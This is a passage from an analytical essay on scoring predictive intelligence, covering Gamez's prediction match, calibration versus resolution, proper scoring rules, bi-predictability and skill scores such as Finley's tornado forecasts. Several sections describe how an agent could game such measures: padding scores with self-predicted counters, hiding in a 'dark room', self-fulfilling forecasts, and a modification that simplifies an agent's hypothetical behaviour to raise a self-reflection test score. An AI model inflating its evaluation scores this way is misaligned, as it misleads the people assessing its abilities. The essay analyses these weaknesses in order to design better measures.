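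Gamez's procedure is more lenient toward an agent with poor senses, because it treats situations that the agent can't distinguish as the same. An agent with a barometer has more distinct situations to predict and can earn more matches in total. But the agent without one only has to report an average to get a perfect match for each situation it can distinguish.

### Telling the wet days from the dry ones

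The constant 5% forecast looks good partly because it is perfectly calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability occur in the long run. In the dry town, the guesser says 5% every day and it rains on 5% of days, so checking the forecasts against the record won't show that they are guesses.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which can choose any sequence of wet and dry days. A forecaster with a fixed rule can lose, for example if Nature makes it rain whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain and keeps it dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can get as close to calibration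 as desired, whatever sequence Nature picks. The forecaster doesn't need to know the long-run frequency of rain beforehand.

What the guesser lacks is resolution, the ability to tell cases apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated this from calibration in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose a forecaster uses several different probabilities Pⱼ, and uses each on nⱼ of the N days. Let fⱼ be the proportion of those nⱼ days on which it rains, and f the proportion of all days on which it rains. Then

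Brier score = Σ (nⱼ/N)(fⱼ − Pⱼ)² − Σ (nⱼ/N)(fⱼ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first sum is the calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second is the resolution, which lowers the score if it rains more often after some forecasts than after others. The last term is the uncertainty of the weather, which the forecaster cannot influence.

Some invented forecasters predict rain in the dry town over 1,000 days, 50 of which are wet. The uncertainty is 0.0475 for all of the forecasters. The barometer reader forecasts a 41% chance of rain on 100 days, of which 41 are wet, and 1% on the other 900, of which 9 are wet. The overconfident reader picks out the same 100 days but forecasts 80%.

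| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Always says "no rain" | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Says "rain" on a random 5% of days | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0950 |
| Barometer reader | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0331 |
| Overconfident barometer reader | 0.0152 | 0.0144 | 0.0483 |

None of the guessers has any resolution, because it rains equally often whatever they forecast. The overconfident reader has as much resolution as the barometer reader but gets a slightly worse Brier score than somebody who says 5% every day, even though the overconfident reader knows more about the weather.

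The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that calibration error is less serious than poor resolution because only calibration error can be corrected statistically after the event. Anyone who keeps a record of the overconfident reader's forecasts will find that the event happens 41% of the time when the reader says "80%", and can lower the score to 0.0331 by replacing 80% with 41%. This kind of correction can't improve the constant forecast, because that forecast is the same every day.

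Resolution is therefore closer to what a measure of intelligence should capture, but it isn't the same as understanding. It exposes a guesser who always says the same thing, yet it doesn't distinguish easy knowledge from hard. For example, a forecaster who predicts light at noon and darkness at midnight has nearly perfect resolution, even though the prediction is as trivial as one about a wall.

Whether a score is good also depends on which guesser we compare it with. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that Murphy's terms are differences between scores. The uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the long-run frequency, and the resolution is how much the actual forecasts would improve on that score if we corrected their calibration. We can then replace the long-run frequency with a better-informed guess and measure the improvement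 over that.

Siegert compared forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 with two simple guessers, using a score that measures, in degrees, how far a predicted distribution is from the observed temperature. The corrected forecasts scored 0.136. A guesser who predicted the same spread of temperatures every year scored 0.22. One who based each prediction on the previous summer scored 0.18, because the temperatures had a clear trend. Using the second guesser as the baseline instead of the first cut the forecasts' resolution from 0.079 to 0.043. Siegert recommends the stronger guesser, because a weak one exaggerates how much the forecasts add.

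### Scores that reward honesty

A forecaster who knows only that an event happens 5% of the time in the long run is right to say 5%, and a good scoring rule should not reward saying anything else. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. In the 1970s, researchers developed such rules into a general method of judging forecasts, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

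The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability of rain is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best report is p = q. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

Some natural alternatives are not strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In the dry town, an honest 5% forecast would score 0.905 on average, while a forecaster who claimed to be certain of no rain would score 0.95. Counting correct answers is proper but not strictly so. If we count a forecast as correct when the outcome it gave the higher probability occurs, forecasts of a 0%, 5% and 49% chance of rain all score 95% in the dry town, although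 they describe very different beliefs.

Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score can be split, like Murphy's, into terms for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The distinction between a calibrated guesser and an informed forecaster therefore doesn't depend on squaring errors.

### Is the prediction match proper?

Gamez's prediction match avoids this problem when the observer knows the actual distribution, because only an accurate forecast gets the full score of 1. Outside a small maze, however, the observer rarely knows the true probabilities and often can judge a forecast only by what actually happened.

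Suppose an observer scores each forecast for a fair coin against the single toss that follows. The truthful 50/50 forecast has a match of 0.459 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that claims to be certain of heads, though it isn't, has a match of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average match is 0.5, which is higher than the truthful forecast's.

The general result is in the literature. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, examined the Hellinger distance because another researcher had proposed it for comparing climate models with observations. For an event with true probability q and forecast probability p, they give the expected distance from a single outcome as

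q√(1 − √p) + (1 − q)√(1 − √(1 − p))

This is generally not smallest at p = q, so the distance is not proper when the observer has only one outcome. The coin figures above follow from this formula but are not from the paper.

With two possible outcomes, an agent always does best by declaring the likelier one certain. If we write p as sin²θ, the expected distance becomes √2 · [q sin(π/4 − θ/2) + (1 − q) sin(θ/2)]. Plotted against θ, this curve bends downwards everywhere between p = 0 and p = 1, so its lowest point must be at one of the ends. For a fair coin the curve is symmetrical, and the truthful forecast is the worst possible report. In the dry town, the honest 5% forecast has an expected match of 0.80, while "certainly no rain" has an expected match of 0.95.

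Collecting more outcomes helps, but slowly. Thorarinsdottir and her colleagues proved that the problem disappears as the number of observations grows without limit. But in simulations of an event with a true probability of 0.25, a forecast of 0.10 still came out closer on average than the true forecast with samples of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations.

To collect a larger sample, the observer must group different occasions together, which can let an agent that only guesses frequencies score well again. When the dry town's forecasts are compared with the rainfall on each day separately, false certainty raises the score. But if all the days go into one group, the actual distribution is 5% rain, and the constant forecast scores a full 1. Grouping only those days that look alike to the agent, as Gamez did with positions in the maze, is a reasonable compromise, but it may not work for a dog, which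 may never see two days that look alike.

The observer also cannot reproduce Gamez's ranking by applying a proper score to single outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1985 result by Nau implying that, for continuous quantities, no proper score ranks forecasts in the same order as their Hellinger distance from the truth.

The observer could replace the Hellinger distance with one derived from a proper score. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend such distances, which remain proper for any number of observations. One of them comes from the Brier score. To turn it into a match between 0 and 1, the observer adds up the squared errors for all the possible values, halves the total and subtracts it from 1. On a single toss of a fair coin, the truthful forecast then scores higher, as it should, with a match of 0.75 against an average of 0.5 for the falsely confident forecast.

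But this replacement raises the score for guessing. When one of k values is certain, the even guess has a match of 1/2 + 1/(2k) on the new scale. With 100 values that is 0.505, about ten times its match under the Hellinger distance. Under a proper score, an agent that knows nothing expects to score best by guessing evenly, but that guess can still score well.

A proper score also does not correct for differences between environments. Suppose it rains on half of all days in another town, and a skilled forecaster there says 80% before half of the days and 20% before the others, with perfect calibration. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.16, more than three times as bad as the 0.0475 of the guesser in the dry town. The difference comes from the uncertainty term, which Zhu and Ebert say has "nothing to do with forecast quality". Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only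 when forecasters face exactly the same situations. Gamez's agents hardly ever do. Meteorologists often report skill scores instead, which measure the improvement over a reference guesser.

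## How can an agent gain points by predicting itself?

A guesser usually earns only part of the marks, but an agent can earn full marks, without luck or any knowledge of the world, by predicting variables that it controls. Gamez describes this weakness in his own measure. He imagines a system that creates many variables, each of which goes up by 1 at every time step, and then correctly predicts all their future values.

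A counter of this kind is a private variable, an internal state that the environment does not affect. Suppose a robot has four sensors and predicts each of them with an average match of 0.3. Before any adjustment for complexity, it scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 at each step. If its programmer adds 96 counters, the robot predicts each one perfectly and its score rises to 97.2, although the counters give it no new information about its environment. With just three counters it would score 4.2, more than the 4 scored by a robot without counters that predicts the same four sensors perfectly.

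Averaging doesn't help, because the 96 counters raise the robot's average match from 0.3 to 0.972. The counters work equally well in a maze, in a street and at the bottom of the sea. Gamez expects his adjustment for complexity to mean that each counter adds little intelligence, but he concedes that the total would still be large because the system would have this intelligence in every possible environment.

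Gamez scores each agent on how well it predicts its own internal states, to be fair to agents with different senses. But his formula doesn't require those states to have any source outside the agent. A machine can therefore exploit the measure by filling its memory with counters and predicting their values, much as wireheading exploits a reward-based measure. An examiner with a list of questions about the room would not give points for predicting counters.

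### Predicting one's own actions

Suppose a robot chooses one of four directions at random and then predicts which way it will go. An outsider would be right a quarter of the time, but the robot has already chosen, so its match is 1. If the observer counts the commands to the robot's motors as internal states, a robot with 50 motors can gain 50 points per step by predicting those commands. The agent in Gamez's maze gains no points this way because it was scored only on the sensor readings that follow an action. Someone applying the measure to a brain would have to separate commands from sensations, which is much harder than in the maze agent.

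Predicting the effect of a command is different from predicting the command itself. A robot that orders its arm to rise and predicts the angle the arm will reach needs some knowledge of its motors, the arm's weight and whatever the hand is holding. This is knowledge of the physical world, even though the prediction is about the robot's own body.

Predictions of more distant actions can also be trivial, even though people often don't know what they will be doing in an hour. An agent that commits itself to turning left for the next thousand steps can predict all thousand commands correctly, because it has already decided what they will be. The more rigidly an agent behaves, the more accurately it can predict itself, so a measure that counted these predictions would reward it for being unable to respond to anything new.

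### The dark room

An agent can also seek out surroundings where nothing happens. Suppose the robot's four sensors have an average match of 0.4 in a busy street and 1 in a dark, silent room. Over a thousand steps it would earn 1,600 points in the street and 4,000 in the room.

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar case, because some theories of the brain make reducing surprise its basic aim. The best known is Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things act to minimize a quantity that sets an upper limit on their surprise. Critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark corner and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection in the form of a conversation.

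Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, sets out a dilemma. If agents calculate surprise from raw sensory data, their best policy is to block out the data or move to the least stimulating place available, such as a dark room. If they can interpret the data as they like, they can always find an interpretation that removes the surprise. Someone who arrives at a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch can decide that it is an athletics meeting. The theory then no longer implies that agents should seek out a dark room, but it seems to be true by definition.

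Friston replies that surprise depends on what an agent expects as well as what it senses. He distinguishes H(s), the uncertainty in the sensations alone, from H(s|m), the average surprise of an agent with model m. In a room that is always dark, H(s) is 0. But if an agent's model gives darkness a probability of only 1/8, each dark moment has a surprise of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An animal that evolved for a lively environment will find the room surprising and leave. Friston accepts that some animals, such as cave dwellers, are at home in the dark. He also accepts that his account contains a tautology, and compares it to the one in natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

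Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, doubt that this explains much. Hunger won't drive a pure minimizer of prediction error out of the room, because growing steadily hungrier is easy to predict. Curiosity might, since exploring now can improve later predictions, but people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it isn't clear that everything they do reduces error in the long run. The remaining reply is that people predict that they won't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky objected that such a claim is either false or so loose that it would fit any behaviour. Similarly, we could say that people dance because they predict that they won't keep still.

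Two replies defend the theory. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that useful predictions are somewhat optimistic. During a famine, an animal still expects to have enough glucose in its blood, and this expectation drives it to look for food. Whether the animal acts to make a prediction true or gives it up depends on how firmly it holds the prediction. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answer that reducing prediction error over the long term requires curious actions, which lead agents out of dark rooms.

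These replies try to explain why animals leave, but someone measuring intelligence has to decide what score to give an agent that stays. Friston's reply makes this harder because it allows for agents that are perfectly adapted to dark rooms, and they would get a perfect score there. Even a badly adapted agent can learn within minutes that the room will still be dark a second later, so its predictions will be accurate even though it may want to leave.

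The optimistic predictions cause a further difficulty because they work partly as goals. The starving animal's expectation of normal glucose would lose points if scored as a forecast, even though it may save the animal's life. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention evidence that depressed people are more realistic and less motivated, so a measure of accuracy might rank them above people who are better at getting what they need. An observer would have to separate an agent's forecasts from its hopes before scoring either, but the theory deliberately treats them as the same kind of state.

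The reply from Seth and colleagues is more useful for a measure because it suggests testing an agent for longer and in more places. Gamez's full formula already does something like this by adding up matches over all the environment states that the agent can tell apart, however long it spends in each. If the dark room is a single state, the robot can score only 4 points there, whereas it would score 1,600 in a street with a thousand distinguishable states. The robot therefore gains from hiding only when an observer estimates its score from the situations it happens to be in.

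An agent that can count can inflate its score even under the full formula. Whether two states are distinct depends partly on the agent's memory. In Gamez's example, an agent that can store only one digit can't tell the sequence 1010 from 010. By the same reasoning, an agent that remembers how long it has been in the dark can tell the fifth dark minute from the sixth. A thousand dark minutes then become a thousand distinct states, worth 4,000 points. An examiner can prevent this by deciding in advance which situations to test and how much weight to give each one.

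### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which machine learning researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing. A forecaster who says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the best possible if the forecast has no effect. But if a famous forecaster announces that the bank will certainly fail, its customers may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail. The forecaster then scores a perfect 0. Proper scores reward honesty on the assumption that forecasters can't change how uncertain the event is, and this forecaster has removed the uncertainty. The same thing can happen within one person. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebos, where confidently expecting relief helps to produce it. An examiner can keep a forecast secret from the bank's customers until the outcome is known, but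 can't so easily keep it secret from the agent that made it.

### Weighting by connection to the environment

Gamez suggests multiplying each internal state's match by the strength of that state's connection to the environment. He proposes measuring the connection with mutual information, Granger causality or something similar, but he doesn't develop the idea further.

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty of a variable X in bits:

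H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between an internal state X and the environment E is the amount by which knowing E reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; E) = H(X) − H(X|E)

Suppose a lamp is on half the time. A sensor that always registers it correctly shares 1 bit with it. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time shares 0.53 bits. To get a weight between 0 and 1, we can divide by the entropy of the internal state:

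w = I(X; E) / H(X)

This formula is one simple choice among several. To apply it to a counter, we could run the robot many times in different environments and read the counter after 50 steps. The counter would be at 50 every time. Since its value is never uncertain, its mutual information with the environment is 0, and we can set the weight to 0. If the counter starts from a random number on each run, its value is uncertain, but knowing the environment doesn't help us guess it, so the weight is again 0. If the four sensors have a weight of 1, the robot's score falls from 97.2 back to 1.2.

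The result depends on comparing separate runs. Suppose an observer has only one day's record of a counter that goes up every hour, and the sun shines for the first twelve hours. The counter takes 24 values, so its entropy is log₂ 24 = 4.58 bits. Knowing whether it is light halves the possible values, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the weight is 0.22. The 96 counters would then earn about 21 points per step, far more than the sensors would. If a candle also burned down steadily through the day, its height would show the exact hour, and the counters would get their full weight back, even though they have no physical connection with the sun or the candle.

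Granger causality avoids this mistake. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. In the usual version, we predict the internal state first from its own past, then from its own past together with the environment's. If the average squared errors of these two predictions are σ₁² and σ₂², the strength of the connection is ln(σ₁²/σ₂²), which is 0 if the environment's past doesn't help. A counter's last value already predicts its next one exactly, so the sun and the candle can't improve the prediction. Both errors are 0 in this case, which makes the formula undefined, but the weight should be 0 because there is no improvement to reward.

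Unfortunately, the same reasoning gives no weight to some real knowledge. Suppose a camera is pointed at a lighthouse that flashes in a long, complicated pattern. Once the pattern has repeated often enough, the camera's own record predicts every flash. Adding a record of the lighthouse doesn't improve the predictions, so the camera gets a weight of 0. But an agent that has worked out the pattern has learned something about the world, and weighting by Granger causality excludes more such knowledge the more regular the world is.

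### Clocks, memories and lamps

An internal clock that runs by itself is a counter. If the measure gives it no weight, an agent that uses the clock to predict sunrise will still get credit, because the sunrise appears in its light sensor. If morning light resets the clock, the clock is partly connected to the environment and should get some weight.

Memory is a more serious problem. Suppose a robot has a row of 96 memory cells behind one of its sensors. At each step, the first cell copies the sensor's current reading and every other cell copies the one in front of it. The robot can predict the next contents of all 96 cells perfectly by looking at what is about to move into them. Every cell holds a past reading of the environment, so it shares information with the environment's past. If the readings are irregular, a cell's own past doesn't predict its next value but the environment's past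 does, so the cell also has a strong Granger connection. If the sensors and cells get full weight, the robot scores 97.2 again. The observer could count only connections with the present environment, but slow sensors would then lose weight too.

An experiment can identify these cases better than either statistic. The observer tests whether changing something outside the agent after it makes a prediction could still alter the predicted value. Nothing outside the robot can alter the counter or the next contents of the memory cells, so these get no weight. Covering the lighthouse would change the camera's readings, so those count. The robot's actions count only if they still depend on what it sees next, which excludes commands it has already fixed. The test is practical in a laboratory, but not for something like a fish's sense of the tide, because the observer can't stop the tide.

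The test still gives weight to states that the agent causes through the environment. A robot could follow a list stored in its memory to switch a lamp on and off in front of its camera, and predict every flash. The bulb might fail, so the prediction is partly about the world. But once the robot has learned that the switch works, predicting the flashes takes no more knowledge than predicting that a wall won't move.

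Excluding everything that an agent controls would be too strict. A pilot who keeps a plane level in gusty weather makes the altimeter easy to predict, and doing so requires a good understanding of the plane and the air. Weighting by connection can remove private variables, but it can't separate the pilot's predictions from the lamp robot's.

The observer must also decide which features of the environment to check for connections with the agent's internal states. Gamez considers searching for the features that share the most information with each internal state, but warns that this could lead to a combinatorial explosion. With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations to try, and each extra feature doubles the number.

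Such a search will also find false connections. Suppose the agent keeps a private variable that switches at random between 0 and 1, and the observer records it ten times. An unrelated signal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten values, so a search through a million unrelated signals will find about a thousand that match perfectly. Any one of them would give the private variable full weight. Longer records make these coincidences rarer, but the observer still has to test each connection on fresh data.

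### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, build the connection between agent and environment into the measure from the start. They define bi-predictability as

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

where S is what the agent observes, A is its action and S′ is what it observes next. The top line is the information that the observation and action together give about the outcome. The bottom line is the total uncertainty in all three. P can't exceed 1/2 in any system outside quantum physics, because the shared information is counted once on top but contributes to both sides of the interaction underneath.

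P reaches 1/2 only if the present and the next state fully determine each other. A simulated double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, came close at about 0.48. Trained programs controlling a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah reached 0.33. Hafez and colleagues attribute the gap to agency, because an agent's choices add uncertainty and different actions can lead to the same result.

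Dividing by the total uncertainty solves part of the problem. An unchanging wall and a dark room have no entropy, so they add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. But a private counter gets the highest possible value, above both the pendulum and the trained programs. If the counter runs through 24 hours and starts again, each value determines the one before and the one after, so P = 4.58 / (4.58 + 4.58) = 1/2.

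A counter can also raise the P of a real agent. Suppose a robot's observations, actions and outcomes have a total entropy of 12 bits, and the shared information is 4 bits, so its P is 0.33. Including the 24-hour counter in its observations raises the shared information to 8.58 bits and the total to 21.17 bits, which increases P to 0.41. P therefore depends on an observer who leaves out private variables, as Gamez's measure does.

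Hafez and colleagues use P mainly to detect when an agent's interaction with its environment has gone wrong. They don't consider it a complete measure of intelligence, which they say also requires learning, self-monitoring and adapting. In 168 trials with the running robot, they disturbed either the environment or the agent, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to the agent's observations. Their monitor detected 89% of the disturbances, while tracking the reward detected 44%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the monitor raised an alarm if any of four quantities changed, whereas the reward is a single quantity. The result supports using P as a warning signal, but it doesn't show how well an agent predicts, since P can also be high for a pendulum, which makes no predictions.

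### When predicting oneself is an ability

A measure that gave no credit for self-prediction would leave out a useful ability. Someone who knows they tend to oversleep can set a second alarm, and an agent that plans several steps ahead has to predict what it will do at each step.

Predicting itself can also help an agent predict others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that predict their own actions and perceptions. Such an agent treats itself as part of the world and is initially uncertain about its own behaviour. If another agent is similar, for example because both are copies of the same program, what it learns about itself is also evidence about the other.

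Meulemans and colleagues use the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In classical game theory, a player should betray even an identical copy of itself. The kind of agent they describe expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is rational here, but the agent's prediction about its copy is correct either way. The mathematics shows that self-prediction can improve predictions about others, but not how much real systems gain from it.

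*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure an agent's self-reflection. It uses the same weighted sum as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, but adds environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. In one of these, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. It gains a point for pushing the button and loses one for not pushing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent loses a point if it would have pushed one had there been one, and gains a point otherwise.

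Always pushing the button therefore earns an average of −0.5 per turn, and never pushing it earns +0.5. An agent that considers only the effects of its actual pushes will keep pushing, because each push earns an immediate point and doesn't reduce later rewards. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps.

A low score here suggests that an agent has failed to consider its own hypothetical behaviour. A high score is weaker evidence of success, since a machine that never pushes anything would get +0.5 without any self-knowledge. Alexander and colleagues average over many environments, which should expose such a machine. But they also describe a modification that can raise an agent's score by making its hypothetical behaviour simpler. The modified agent checks whether its history contains an action it would never have taken and, if so, repeats one fixed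 action from then on. Its history never contains such an action in real play, so its actual behaviour stays the same, but the environment's simulations of it become easy to predict. In their experiments, the change seemed to improve the results of some standard agents, so a test designed to measure self-reflection can also reward an agent for having simpler hypothetical behaviour.

A score could separate real self-prediction from the trivial kind by adding three conditions. First, the examiner should choose the questions, so that the agent can't add easy ones about its own counters. Alexander and colleagues include an environment that does this, in which the agent has to judge statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1".

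Secondly, the agent shouldn't be able to make its answer true by acting on it. If the agent is a program, the examiner can question one copy and observe another that never saw the question. This works only if identically trained copies behave identically. People can't be copied, so an examiner would have to ask a person about many situations and wait for them to forget their answers before observing their behaviour.

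The third condition requires the agent to predict itself better than an outsider who has studied its past behaviour. Researchers have also made this comparison with language models. If the agent's average match is 0.9 and the outsider's is 0.6, the agent earns the difference, 0.3. An agent that always turns left earns nothing, because the outsider can predict it just as well. An agent that follows a secret random list would easily beat the outsider, so the examiner must also check that the agent's actions change with the situation, and give no credit if they don't.

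The examiner should report the self-prediction result separately from the score for predicting the environment, because a program can be good at one and not the other. A program could meet all the conditions by running a copy of itself in each imagined situation and reporting what the copy did. Its answers would be accurate and might help it plan, but it could produce them without understanding why it acts as it does.

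## What does subtracting chance-level accuracy fix?

Gamez suggests removing the credit for guessing by subtracting the match that a random distribution would get from the match of the agent's prediction. Meteorologists usually go a step further and divide the result by the largest gain possible, which gives a skill score:

skill = (A − A_ref) / (A_max − A_ref)

Here A is the agent's accuracy, A_ref is a reference guesser's, and A_max is that of perfect predictions. A perfect agent scores 1, and an agent that does no better than the guesser scores 0. For example, if a sensor has four possible values and one is certain to occur, a guess that gives each value equal probability has a match of 0.293. Subtracting this from an agent's match of 0.8 leaves 0.507, so the agent's skill is 0.507/(1 − 0.293) = 0.72.

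Both versions correct some faults of the raw sum. A robot with a thousand sensors that pick up only static no longer scores above zero by predicting 50/50, because the reference guesser makes the same predictions. An agent also can't raise its total by adding bad predictions. The 91 predictions with a match of 0.1 that beat the crowd agent would now score about −18 in total if each concerned a variable with four values.

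If every agent answers the same list of questions, subtracting chance-level accuracy lowers every total by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. It can affect the ranking only when agents predict different things or different numbers of things, as they do in Gamez's measure.

Subtraction alone gives the agent a little more credit for picking out one possibility among many, and dividing removes that extra credit. Under subtraction, a perfect prediction scores 0.541 if the variable has two values and 0.949 if it has a hundred, but dividing raises both scores to 1. Dividing also fails for a fair coin, because the even guess is already perfect and the skill is 0 divided by 0. The usual remedy is to add up the gains over many predictions before dividing.

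### Finley's tornadoes

Skill scores grew out of an argument about tornado forecasts. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of forecasts. Usually twice a day, he had said whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
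| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that G. K. Gilbert pointed out within two months that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult, when tornadoes were very rare.

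Yet Finley did know something about tornadoes. One followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. To measure this knowledge, we can compare him with a random forecaster who also says "tornado" 100 times but picks the occasions blindly. Since tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of occasions, this forecaster expects about 1.8 hits. Adding the expected correct forecasts of no tornado gives 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all, or 94.7%. Finley's skill is therefore

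(96.6 − 94.7) / (100 − 94.7) ≈ 0.36

Meteorologists call this the Heidke score, after a 1926 paper, although the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had worked it out for Finley's forecasts in 1888.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce had proposed a different score in 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the forecasts and a random one made the rest, and asked what share the infallible forecaster would need to produce Finley's results. The answer is the proportion of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the proportion of other occasions on which he gave a false alarm:

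28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 ≈ 0.52

Both scores start from the 52.4 more correct forecasts Finley made than expected from a random forecaster who predicted tornadoes as often as he did. The Heidke score divides this gain by the 147.4 mistakes expected from that forecaster. The Peirce score divides it by 100.1, the mistakes expected from a random forecaster who predicts tornadoes only 51 times, as often as they occurred. Finley predicted them nearly twice as often as they occurred, which lowers his Heidke score.

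The Peirce and Heidke scores can rank two sets of forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose Finley had issued 400 more warnings, of which 12 were correct and 388 were false alarms. His Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.62, while his Heidke score would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.12. The Peirce score would have risen because each extra hit adds 1/51 to it and each extra false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian guide to forecast scores, points out that the Peirce score approaches the hit rate when events are rare.

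### Easy cases and mixed cases

Rare events come with many easy forecasts that nothing will happen. Glahn (2005) warned that these would dominate a summary score such as Heidke's, but Finley's figures suggest that their effect is small. If he had added 10,000 correct forecasts of "no tornado" in midwinter, his accuracy would have risen to 99.3%, but his Heidke score would have risen only from 0.355 to 0.368. A random forecaster also gets nearly all the easy cases right, so subtracting its accuracy removes most of their effect on the score.

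Another option is to leave out the easy cases. Gilbert divided Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 0.23. Subtracting the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both numbers reduces this to 0.22. But leaving out the easy cases requires an examiner to decide first which event matters, and a universal measure doesn't single out any event.

Doolittle distrusted the score he had worked out. He objected to any averaging over different classes of prediction, and thought that removing chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

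An example supports him. It rains on 80% of days in one town and 5% in another. A forecaster who knows only this says "rain" every day in the wet town and "no rain" every day in the dry one. Over 1,000 days in each, the forecaster is right 87.5% of the time. Someone who said "rain" equally often but at random across all those days would be right 50% of the time, so the forecaster's Heidke score is 0.75. But within either town the skill is 0, because the forecast never changes. Gamez's measure adds up predictions about very different internal states, so an examiner who used one chance level for all of them could create apparent skill in the same way.

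### Correcting an exam for guessing

Examiners have their own version of the skill score. On a test with k options per question, they subtract a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones:

corrected score = right − wrong / (k − 1)

On an exam with 100 questions and four options for each, a candidate who guesses every answer gets 25 right and 75 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 25 − 75/3 = 0. A candidate who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 70 − 30/3 = 60. If no question is left blank, the corrected score divided by the number of questions equals the skill score with an even guess as the reference, which here is (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.6.

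The formula assumes that a candidate either knows an answer or has no idea. Someone who knows 60 answers and can rule out two options on each of the others will get 80 right and 20 wrong on average, for a corrected score of about 73. That seems fair, since ruling out options takes knowledge.

But the formula doesn't correct for easy questions. If all 100 questions are sums such as 2 + 2, a candidate who gets them all right scores 100 both before and after the correction. The correction removes only marks gained by guessing, and everyone knows these answers.

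Psychologists also need to correct for chance when two people classify the same cases, such as two doctors reading the same scans. Jacob Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. When kappa is used to compare forecasts with the observed weather, it is the same as the Heidke score.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose an agent detects 90% of the events in its environment and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. It is then right 90% of the time, however common events are. If events make up half of all cases, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If they make up 1%, chance agreement is 88.4% and kappa falls to 0.14. The Peirce score is 0.8 in both environments.

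The low kappa is informative, because only about one in twelve of the agent's alarms is now correct. But the agent's ability to tell events from non-events hasn't changed. This example shows that the Heidke Skill Score isn't safe to compare across different datasets, at least if we want to compare the agents and not their surroundings. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for meteorologists, however, recommends the score as safe for comparisons across datasets.

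### Which guesser should be the reference?

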